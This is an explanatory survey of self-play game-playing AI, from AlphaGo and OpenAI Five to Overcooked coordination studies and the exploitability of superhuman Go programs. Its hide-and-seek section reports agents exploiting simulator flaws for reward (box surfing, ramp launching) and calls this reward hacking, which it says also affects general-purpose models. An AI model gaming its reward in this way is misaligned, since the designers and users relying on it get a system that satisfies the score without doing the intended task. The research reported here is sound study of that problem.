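### Comparing the costs

| System | Game | Training run | Training experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 40 days | 29 million games |
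| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, restricted | Ten months, with up to about 3,000 GPUs and 172,800 CPUs | 45,000 years of play |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 44 days, with 12 agents learning at once | About 190 billion steps per main agent |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | 7.21 million updates | 5.5 billion games |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days | 163 million games |
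| Generals.io agent (2026) | Generals.io | 4 GPUs for a week | About 40 billion turns |

The units in the last column cannot be converted into one another. Even counts of games may not be comparable. AlphaGo Zero played fewer games than Ataraxos, but it ran 1,600 simulations before each move during self-play, while Ataraxos used search only in matches. GPUs have also become much faster since 2019, so a GPU-day represents different amounts of computation in different rows.

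An H200 performs at most about one petaflop/s in the number format commonly used for training, so the Generals.io run, which used four of them for a week, did no more than about 28 petaflop/s-days of work. OpenAI Five used about 770 just to update its network, at least about 27 times as much, but Dota 2 is also a much more complicated game.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports training a program from scratch in 2.5 days on eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, whereas AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 45,000 TPU-hours. But the GPU-trained program did not match AlphaZero's result. It scored 53% against a version of Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move, and AlphaZero's opponent examined that many in about three milliseconds. The newer Stockfish judges each position better, but the limit is still a severe handicap.

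### Faster simulators or better algorithms?

Only Stratego allows a direct comparison between an expensive agent and a cheaper, stronger one. Ataraxos needed about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash, a reduction that must come from the learning method and from search during play. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of earlier efforts in the millions of dollars and their own at a few thousand. If we cautiously take these figures as $2 million and $8,000, the total cost fell by a factor of 250. Playing fewer games accounts for a factor of 34, and a lower cost per game accounts for the remaining factor of about seven.

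The games were cheaper partly because a simulator runs millions of moves per second on GPUs and partly because the chips are newer. Some of the computation has also moved from training to play, since Ataraxos has to search before it moves and DeepNash did not.

For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues measured the simulator's speed separately. Their old simulator ran 8,800 turns per second on a 64-thread machine. The new one ran 684,000 on the same machine, a 78-fold increase due entirely to better software. Moving it to one H200 GPU raised the speed to 42.8 million turns per second, another factor of 63.

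Training sped up by much less than the simulator's factor of 4,900. At the old simulator's 8,800 turns per second, simulating the final agent's 40 billion turns would have taken about 54 days on one machine, compared with seven days for the whole run. With the new simulator, running and updating the network takes nearly all the time, so an even faster simulator would barely help. Further speedups have to come from the learning itself. For example, selecting which decisions to learn from cut a training round from about 20 seconds to nine.

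### What each new game still requires

Fast simulators are possible here because the games have short, exact rules. Games with more complicated rules take more work to reproduce. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and in all of them every square matched the real game's software after every turn.

Each agent also needed its own training run, as AlphaZero did for each of its games. The Ataraxos team reused only the general design for other games, including a smaller version of Stratego and the cooperative card game Hanabi. The Generals.io simulator supports team games and free-for-alls, but Straka and colleagues trained their agent only for one-on-one play and left the other modes for future work.

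Compute figures for the final run also leave out the experiments around it. Training the Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours, and testing schedules, rewards and filtering took another 2,878, more than four times as many.

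## What strategies did the agents find that people had not?

Self-play agents rediscovered much of what human players already knew and found some good strategies that people had overlooked. Agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek also learned to exploit flaws in the simulator. A reward for winning encourages all three equally, so researchers have to look at how an agent won to tell them apart.

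### Move 37

In March 2016, on the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to stop a stone from extending towards the centre. According to the website Neuron Makers, they normally play it on the third or fourth line, because pressing down from the fifth gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. The professional Michael Redmond, who was commentating, thought the move was probably a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

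This version of AlphaGo had learned from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to make the same move. It put the probability at 1 in 10,000 (Brinkmann et al., 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). Imitation alone would almost never have produced the move, so AlphaGo presumably found its merits through its look-ahead search and value network. DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine", but that the move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative.

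A move can be unlikely without being good, and a single win can't show how much this move contributed. People can also find such moves. In the fourth game, the only one he won, Lee played a move whose probability DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000.

### Corner sequences and ladders

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, so it had to rediscover any human knowledge that appeared in its play. Silver and colleagues tracked its progress over three days of training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory, and after 70 hours its games involved several battles at once.

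Joseki, standard corner sequences that players regard as fair to both sides, offer the clearest comparison with people. During training, AlphaGo Zero found five joseki that professionals use, which is good evidence that they are sound, since people and the program arrived at them independently. At ten hours, its most common corner sequence was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often played the same sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that they had not known.

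In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, DeepMind researcher Joel Leibo said that AlphaGo Zero's progress "sort of mirrored" the order in which people learn. Ladders are an exception. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every step. The chase fails if it runs into another of the fleeing player's stones, which may be on the far side of the board. Beginners learn ladders early because each step repeats the last, so the pattern is easy to follow to its end. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. One likely reason is that it had no general rule for continuing a pattern. It had to search dozens of moves ahead or learn from many games that a distant stone could decide a local fight.

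Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a program modelled on AlphaZero, grew stronger through most of its training without playing more like a professional. Facebook AI (2019) reports that its ability to predict professionals' moves stopped improving after less than 10% of its training, while its strength kept rising. The final version won 60% of its games against an earlier prototype, which had already won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

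### Unusual play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five also became more like human players before developing its own style. Berner and colleagues write that early in training it sought large team fights instead of gathering resources, and either won in under 20 minutes or fell too far behind to recover. Later it learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights when it was losing.

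OpenAI Five still differed from human teams in moving heroes between areas of the map much more often. Human teams usually assign each hero to one area and only occasionally change the assignment. People also tend to be cautious when a hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was still worth the risk. It used resources and abilities with long recharge times more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

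Players who save an ability for later use it less often. If it takes two minutes to recharge, a player who always uses it immediately can use it about 20 times in 40 minutes. A player who waits an extra minute each time can use it only about 13 times, so those uses have to be considerably better on average to make up for it.

This makes the agent's habit plausible, but Berner and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences made it stronger. Their description summarises comments by human players, and they add that the shaped reward probably influenced the agent's style. The agent's direct access to exact health values may also have contributed to its precise attacks.

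In the first AlphaStar league for StarCraft II, according to DeepMind, agents initially favoured risky early attacks, such as the cannon rush. They later dropped these for other strategies, such as building more workers at a base than usual to strengthen their economy, or sacrificing two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. Grandmaster players later beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes, so a strategy the agents dropped wasn't necessarily bad.

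Professionals disagreed about how new AlphaStar's play was. TLO said that it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", while MaNa was surprised by its "very human style". Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called the final version's play "unimaginably unusual" in a statement published by DeepMind. Both views could be right, since DeepMind trained the agents both to stay close to human strategies and to beat a league of unusual opponents. However, all three players advised the project. Their general impressions are also weaker evidence of novelty than the corner sequences in Go, which anyone can look up in records of professional games.

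### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, built a hide-and-seek game in which they could watch one strategy lead to another. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated space with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see other agents and objects only if they were in front of them and nothing blocked the view.

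Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent received a reward during that time. At each later step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Any agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points, and agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

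The agents trained by self-play with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Six strategies emerged in turn. The figure for the last one comes from Quanta Magazine, and the others from Baker and colleagues:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using a ramp to jump into the fort | Seekers | 100 million |
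| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking the boxes before building the fort | Hiders | 458 million |

These numbers are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, agents trained with the standard settings began locking the ramps away after 132 million games, or 34 hours.

The researchers had expected that to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in. This worked because agents in the simulator moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that grabbed the box underneath it could therefore move the box along with itself, whereas a person standing on a box would have to push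 against something else.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes, but this only partly worked. Teams with one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. Larger teams divided the work. Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more.

Competition was important in producing this sequence. For comparison, Baker and colleagues rewarded other agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for hiding or seeking. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' locations counted as new, but much less when the reward covered everything they could observe. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes their behaviour as seemingly undirected, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

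The simple reward was not enough to produce these strategies on its own, because the design of the game and the size of the training batches also mattered. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when each team had a single agent. Without walls, one-agent teams reached only two stages, in which hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Agents trained on small batches of data did not get as far as locking the ramps away.

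### Why the reward does not rule out exploits

Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the ways in which agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, lists three others:

- Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.
- Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area by abusing the way the simulator handled contact between objects.
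- Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards.

Training encourages such tricks for the same reason that it encourages good play. Suppose a seeker climbs into the fort by an ordinary ramp, and a hider is visible for 100 of the 144 steps after the preparation phase. The seeker gains 100 points and loses 44, for a total of 56. It would get the same total if it arrived on a surfing box and a hider was visible for just as long. PPO therefore tends to make either route more likely. The reward does not depend on whether the designers intended the move or whether it would work with a real box. Researchers call this problem reward hacking, and it also affects today's general-purpose AI models.

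Whether a strategy is sound or an exploit depends on what the simulator is supposed to represent. In Go, the simulated rules are the rules people play by, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also trained in the games people play, so a quirk of the software would work in a real match too. Hide-and-seek was meant to teach skills for a physical world, where box surfing is useless.

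Even a strategy that breaks no rules may work only against the agent's training partners. Vinyals and colleagues warn that strategies found through self-play may not work against people. Testing for this requires opponents from outside the training process.

Some strategies surprised the researchers without exploiting a flaw in the physics. In another of Baker and colleagues' games, three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This protected the food efficiently and would work in the physical world, so it was a flaw only in that the researchers had wanted to see a large fort.

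### Did people learn to play better Go?

After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie said that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for signs of this in 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, KataGo picked its own preferred move and estimated the chance of winning after both moves. The quality score was

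100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. Professionals had chosen KataGo's preferred move about 40% of the time, so Ke Jie was exaggerating.

The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the best players and strong programs became available. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and found that players now made these novel moves sooner. Before the new programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves scored 1.11 points higher than before, while other moves scored 0.60 points higher. The comparison adjusts for differences between players and between stages of the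 game.

These figures only weakly support the title's claim that novelty improved decisions. Novel moves became nearly as good as ordinary ones but still scored about 0.09 points lower. There is also only one such move per game, so its extra improvement of 0.51 points, spread over 60 moves, directly raises the average by less than 0.01. An early novel move might lead to better decisions later in the game, but the analysis doesn't test that.

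The evidence that Go programs caused the overall improvement is stronger. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals after the first public release of such a program. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea. Players serving in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

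### Understanding or memory?

Shin and colleagues found evidence that players had not simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed every decision that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, where players could hardly have memorised the best move.

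In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale objects that people don't memorise whole boards. Players learn joseki for each corner separately, and the corners barely affect one another early on, so the whole board can be new while every part of it is familiar. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the position became new at move 7, but up to move 36 both sides played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Programs also often rate more than ten early moves about equally good, so a player may know the reply to a move that KataGo ranked second.

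This objection to the tests is convincing. Players who memorise better openings do play better, but that is weak evidence that they understand the game more deeply. tuesdaybornwhale also points out that earlier work by members of the same team found no improvement after move 60, in games that usually last about 240 moves. Shin and colleagues limited their study to the opening because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated there. Brinkmann and colleagues report a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program, which also fits with copying.

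But the quality score may miss some improvement later in the game. Many games are already lopsided by that stage, which makes the score less sensitive to how well people play. Once a player's chance of winning is down to 10%, even a terrible move can't lower it by more than 10 percentage points.

Whatever human players learned, they remained weaker than the agents. Lantz's *Go lives* describes a 2026 match in which the top human player, Shin Jinseo, faced KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two.

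### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people ideas taken directly from AlphaZero's chess network. The network represents each position as thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of these numbers that were higher along the line of play AlphaZero's search chose than along lines it rejected. If the plan was to avoid something, they looked for combinations that were consistently lower. They treated each combination as a possible concept.

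They then selected concepts that another player could learn and that people might not already have. To test whether a concept could be learned, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To find concepts that might be new to people, they kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's representation of AlphaZero's games than from its representation of grandmasters' games.

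In one example, a grandmaster in the study moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around the opponent's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are both familiar ideas in chess, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way.

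Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If studying had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

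The improvement is probably real, but its cause is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them a particular concept. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the test concepts could have settled the question, but the study had no such group.

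## What happens when the rules, maps or teammates change?

OpenAI Five kept playing well when the rules of Dota 2 changed, but it always continued training under the new rules. AlphaStar played its ranked games only on maps it had practised on. In cooperative games, agents that train with copies of themselves often work badly with people, because they learn to rely on their partner acting like a copy.

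### The version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played

When OpenAI Five beat OG, the game had two restrictions, and scripts made several decisions that a human player would normally make. Berner and colleagues list them:

| Part of the game | Normal Dota 2 | OpenAI Five's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 117 to choose from | 17 to choose from |
| Items and power-ups that let a player control several units | Available | Removed |
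| Buying items | The player decides | A script follows a list for each hero |
| Improving a hero's abilities | The player decides | A script follows a fixed order |
| Choosing which items to keep ready for use | The player decides | A script keeps roughly the most valuable ones |
| The courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes | The player controls it | A script controls it |

The limits on heroes and items applied to both teams, but the scripts affected only OpenAI Five. The hero limit removed most of the game's variety. There are 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups with 17 heroes, whereas 117 heroes would allow about 2.2 × 10^16, or 4.6 billion times as many.

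Berner and colleagues left out the items because controlling several units would have taken more engineering. They believe the agent could have played better without the scripts, but saw no need to remove them once it was beating the best teams. Its wins therefore don't show that the network could have learned the scripted tasks itself.

Berner and colleagues trained agents with hero pools of different sizes to measure how much a larger pool slows training. An agent with 80 heroes learned about 80% as fast as one with 17, so it needed about 25% more updates to reach the same rating. They suggest that a full training run with the larger pool would reach a similar level with roughly 20% more training.

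That is optimistic, because the experiment covered only early training. The test games also all used the same five heroes, so the result measures how much the extra heroes slowed the agent's progress with those five, not how well it played the other 75.

OpenAI had less success when it actually tried to add heroes. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new ones. The agent was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI did not find out why. The network may have been too small, or the agent may have needed more training to play the new heroes as well as the earlier ones. OpenAI also dropped Lich, one of the earlier heroes, after an update changed his abilities significantly.

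### One courier instead of five

In normal Dota 2, each team has a single courier, which the enemy can kill. Until August 2018, each hero in OpenAI Five's games had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the agent developed its characteristic high-pressure style because the couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, which let its heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

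The agent had trained with a single courier for less than a week when it lost to two professional teams at The International. OpenAI did not believe the new rule caused the losses, and an earlier result supports this. Berner and colleagues report that the agent lost two games out of three to the professional Team Secret on 9 August, under the old rule. The teams at The International were also much stronger than the one it had beaten in public earlier that month, and a third party had chosen the line-ups. With so many differences, the losses are weak evidence about the effect of the courier rule.

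Line-ups can matter a lot even when the rules stay the same. In that earlier public match, OpenAI Five won the first two games, but OpenAI reports that it lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. The agent had trained with random line-ups, so it may have lost because its line-up was weak rather than because it was unfamiliar.

### How surgery preserved a trained network

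Dota 2's publisher, Valve, kept releasing updates during the project, and OpenAI's engineers kept adding information, actions and items to the agent's version of the game. Many of these changes altered the shape of the network, so the old weights no longer fitted. Starting again each time would have been too slow and expensive, so the engineers altered the trained network, in a process they called surgery, and then continued training.

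The aim was for the new policy to act exactly as the old one did. If only the network changes, the condition is

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

If the agent also receives new information, the two policies no longer have the same inputs. The condition then compares what they do in the same game situation, s:

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every s

where E is the program that turns the situation into numbers for the network.

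Suppose one unit in the network calculates 2x + 3y, and the engineers want to add a third input, z, such as the time until a power-up appears. If they give z a weight of zero, the unit calculates 2x + 3y + 0z, so its output stays the same whatever the value of z. Training can then change that weight if the new information is useful.

Enlarging the LSTM, the network's memory, from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder because each unit's output feeds back into the others at the next step. The team gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. Large random weights would have disturbed the existing behaviour. If all the new weights had been zero, the new units would have stayed identical throughout training.

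New actions could also damage old skills. A script at first controlled buyback, which lets a dead hero return to the game immediately. When the developers switched this decision to the network in one step, the network used buyback less well than the script had. Both sides in the training games were now misusing it, and the agent changed its wider strategy to suit such games. The developers then introduced such changes gradually, from 0% to 100% of training games. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and made the change more slowly.

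OpenAI performed over twenty surgeries in ten months. It used one to move the agent to a new version of Dota 2 with only eight days left to train on it before the match against OG. Berner and colleagues found that after such updates the old policy usually played well enough to adapt smoothly.

This is good evidence that the skill did not depend on every detail of the rules. But the agent kept training after each update, so its later wins measure how well it adapted, not how well it would have played without further practice. Berner and colleagues also warn that when agents trained on different versions of Dota 2 play each other, the one trained on the version in use has an advantage.

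### Rerun: the same game from scratch

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, to assess the benefits and drawbacks of surgery. Rerun started from random weights and used the final game version and network design throughout.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Ten months | Two months |
| Computation for updating the network | 770 petaflop/s-days | 150 petaflop/s-days |
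| Major surgeries | Over twenty | None |

Rerun used about 20% as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against the final version, equivalent to a lead of about 680 Elo points. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run.

Surgery was still useful while the game and the network were changing. Changes came every week or two, and an agent needed two months to become strong, so the team could not have restarted training after each one. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty full restarts would have taken 40 months, although the team would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun also depended on the design and settings the team had worked out during the first ten months.

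OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached. Its inherited weights, the many experimental settings it went through, and the smaller network it used at first may each have limited it. Rerun differed in all three respects, so comparing the two can't show which mattered most. Surgery made it difficult to remove anything, so the network continued to receive some obsolete inputs, which the engineers fixed at constant values.

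Starting with the complete game also caused a problem the original agent had not had. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. When Rerun's agents began using it, their rating fell. OpenAI then repeated the experiment with the item banned from the shop, and the rating kept rising. OpenAI Five had first encountered Divine Rapier after months of training. Berner and colleagues suspect that it coped better because its heroes were by then sharing all their rewards, so losing the item to a teammate mattered less to any one hero.

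### Four of the seven StarCraft maps

A StarCraft map determines where players can build bases, how far apart the bases are and which entrances players can block. It therefore affects how early an attack can arrive and how a player should defend against it.

Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before DeepMind tested AlphaStar. Four of the seven maps in the new selection were also in the old one. Vinyals and colleagues ran the agents on those four instead of retraining them. The ladder's rules allowed this, since human players also need to select only four maps.

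AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating therefore describes its strength on familiar maps. The agents did not play on the three new maps, which would have been a simple test of whether their strategies depended on particular distances and entrances. Blizzard also adjusts the relative strength of the game's units from time to time, and AlphaStar was evaluated on only one version.

### Why a copy is a poor practice partner

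Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and either convention works equally well. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one convention and then pass its partner every time. If it meets an independently trained agent that is equally likely to have learned either convention, they have an even chance of colliding, because nothing in its training taught it to watch which side its partner chose.

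This problem is less serious in a zero-sum game, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with two small examples. In the competitive one, the agent makes a move that will earn it 3 points if its opponent replies correctly and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent makes a move that will earn both players 8 points if its partner replies correctly but only 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake.

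The guarantee in competitive games applies only to an agent that plays close to perfectly, so an opponent may still beat an imperfect agent by looking for its weaknesses. But in a cooperative game, even a perfect plan can fail if the partner doesn't know it. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the card game Hanabi, in which agents learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human player would understand immediately.

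### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The study used five kitchens. Some had narrow passages where the cooks could block each other, and others required them to divide the work.

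The researchers compared three main types of agent, all trained with PPO. One trained by self-play and another within a small population of agents. The third practised with a network that had learned to imitate people from about half of the 12 to 17 human games recorded in each kitchen. In most kitchens the third agent began with self-play, because agents that practised with this network from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

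Carroll and colleagues first paired the agents with a second human model, trained on the other half of the recordings. The self-play agents scored far lower with this model than with copies of themselves, and the agent that had practised with a human model scored much higher than they did.

They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall leads over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01) were statistically significant.

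These results exclude 41 of about 300 games. In many of the excluded games, participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits, for example by getting in its way, instead of cooking. When Carroll and colleagues included all the games, the lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence from real people is therefore weaker than the evidence from simulated ones. One likely reason is that people learned how the self-play agents behaved and adjusted to them, which the human model could not do.

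Carroll and colleagues also offer speculative observations about how the agents failed. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic should flow in one direction for each part of the job. They kept colliding with anyone going the other way until that person gave in. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top of two pots. It would wait for a person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other one.

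### Practising with more varied partners

The agent that practised with a human model may have done better just because its partner was less predictable. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, but later researchers found that training with varied partners could help a lot even without human data.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues describe a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents could settle on different conventions, and saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end. A new agent then trained with all 96 saved partners, which varied in skill. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. AlphaStar also trained against past versions, but in Fictitious Co-Play the old versions stand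 in for less skilled partners.

The researchers tested several versions of the method with a model of human play and with untrained partners that acted at random. The scores are average deliveries per game:

| Practice partners | With the human model | With untrained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
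| Agents from all three stages of training | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| All three stages and varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

Including weaker partners made the largest difference. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than both self-play and an agent trained with a human model, and participants preferred playing with it. This doesn't show that human data is unnecessary in general, because Strouse and colleagues based their human models on only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

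Self-play partners can also differ in skill and conventions while all pursuing the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes longer to make than onion soup. Agents trained to maximise the score all make onion soup, so an agent that has practised only with them interferes with a person who prefers to make tomato soup. The paper's solution is to include practice partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

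Another approach is to train partners to follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score that participants achieved with an expert human partner, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.045) and came from one kitchen.

### New partners in new kitchens

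Most of this research changed the partner but kept the kitchen the same. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changed both. The researchers first trained self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with early, middle and late versions of six of those agents. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some ability to anticipate its partner's actions.

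This method, called CECP, had not trained in any of the five original kitchens, whereas most of its competitors had trained separately in each one. CECP still achieved the highest average score there when paired with other independently trained agents. In 100 new kitchens, the methods that had trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely. An agent can therefore play very well in one layout without learning to cook in another. This is why AlphaStar's three missing maps matter, although StarCraft maps may differ less in the skills they require.

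Varying the kitchens alone did not solve the problem of conventions. In a simpler game, two agents earned a reward only if they stood on the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions could handle new positions, but they scored lower with an unfamiliar partner. They scored about half as much as CECP when both the positions and the partner were new.

CECP also did best with people. In a study, 73 participants played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. CECP scored highest in both kitchens and received the best ratings for adapting to its partner.

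Some of its behaviour did depend on its partner's skill. In one situation, it could put an onion in a nearby pot that needed two more or in another pot that needed only one. With a well-trained partner, it tended to use the nearby pot and leave the partner to add the last onion. With a less trained partner, it more often filled the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

The kitchens differed only in orientation and in the positions of the onions, pots and delivery points. Recipes and rules stayed the same, so CECP's success does not show that it could handle a new task. Zhang and colleagues say its performance is limited by the variety of partners and kitchens in its training.

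### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five worked well with human teammates, which surprised OpenAI because the company had expected cooperation to need special training. The system had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and the Overcooked results suggest that it should have struggled alongside people. Testers reported feeling supported by their AI teammates. One tester, the Dota 2 commentator Sheever, said that a hero on her team "gave his life for me at some point".

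The public could also play alongside the agent for a weekend in April 2019. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times the number of competitive ones. This shows that people wanted to play with the agent, but the number of games and the testers' impressions don't measure how well the mixed teams coordinated.

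Carroll and colleagues argue that such teams may have done well because of the agent's individual ability. This is plausible, because a hero that fights well helps its team even if its teammates have other plans. In a narrow kitchen, by contrast, one cook going the wrong way can stop both from working. Replacing the agents in a mixed team with human players of similar individual skill would help separate good teamwork from good individual play.

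## How can a much weaker player beat a superhuman agent?

A weaker player can win by steering the game into a kind of position the stronger agent misjudges. Researchers trained a Go program that beats KataGo in most games, even though human amateurs can beat the new program. One of the researchers then learned the trick from the program's games and beat KataGo without computer help.

### Average results and the worst case

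An agent can win most of its games and still lose almost every time to one opponent, as the copy of AlphaStar in the ROA-Star study did. Anyone who learns to play like that opponent will beat it too. Exploitability measures this weakness directly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula for two-player zero-sum games:

exploitability = max u − v*

Here u is an opponent's average reward against the agent, and the maximum is over every strategy the opponent could use. v* is the opponent's average reward when both sides play a Nash equilibrium. An agent that plays its part of an equilibrium has zero exploitability.

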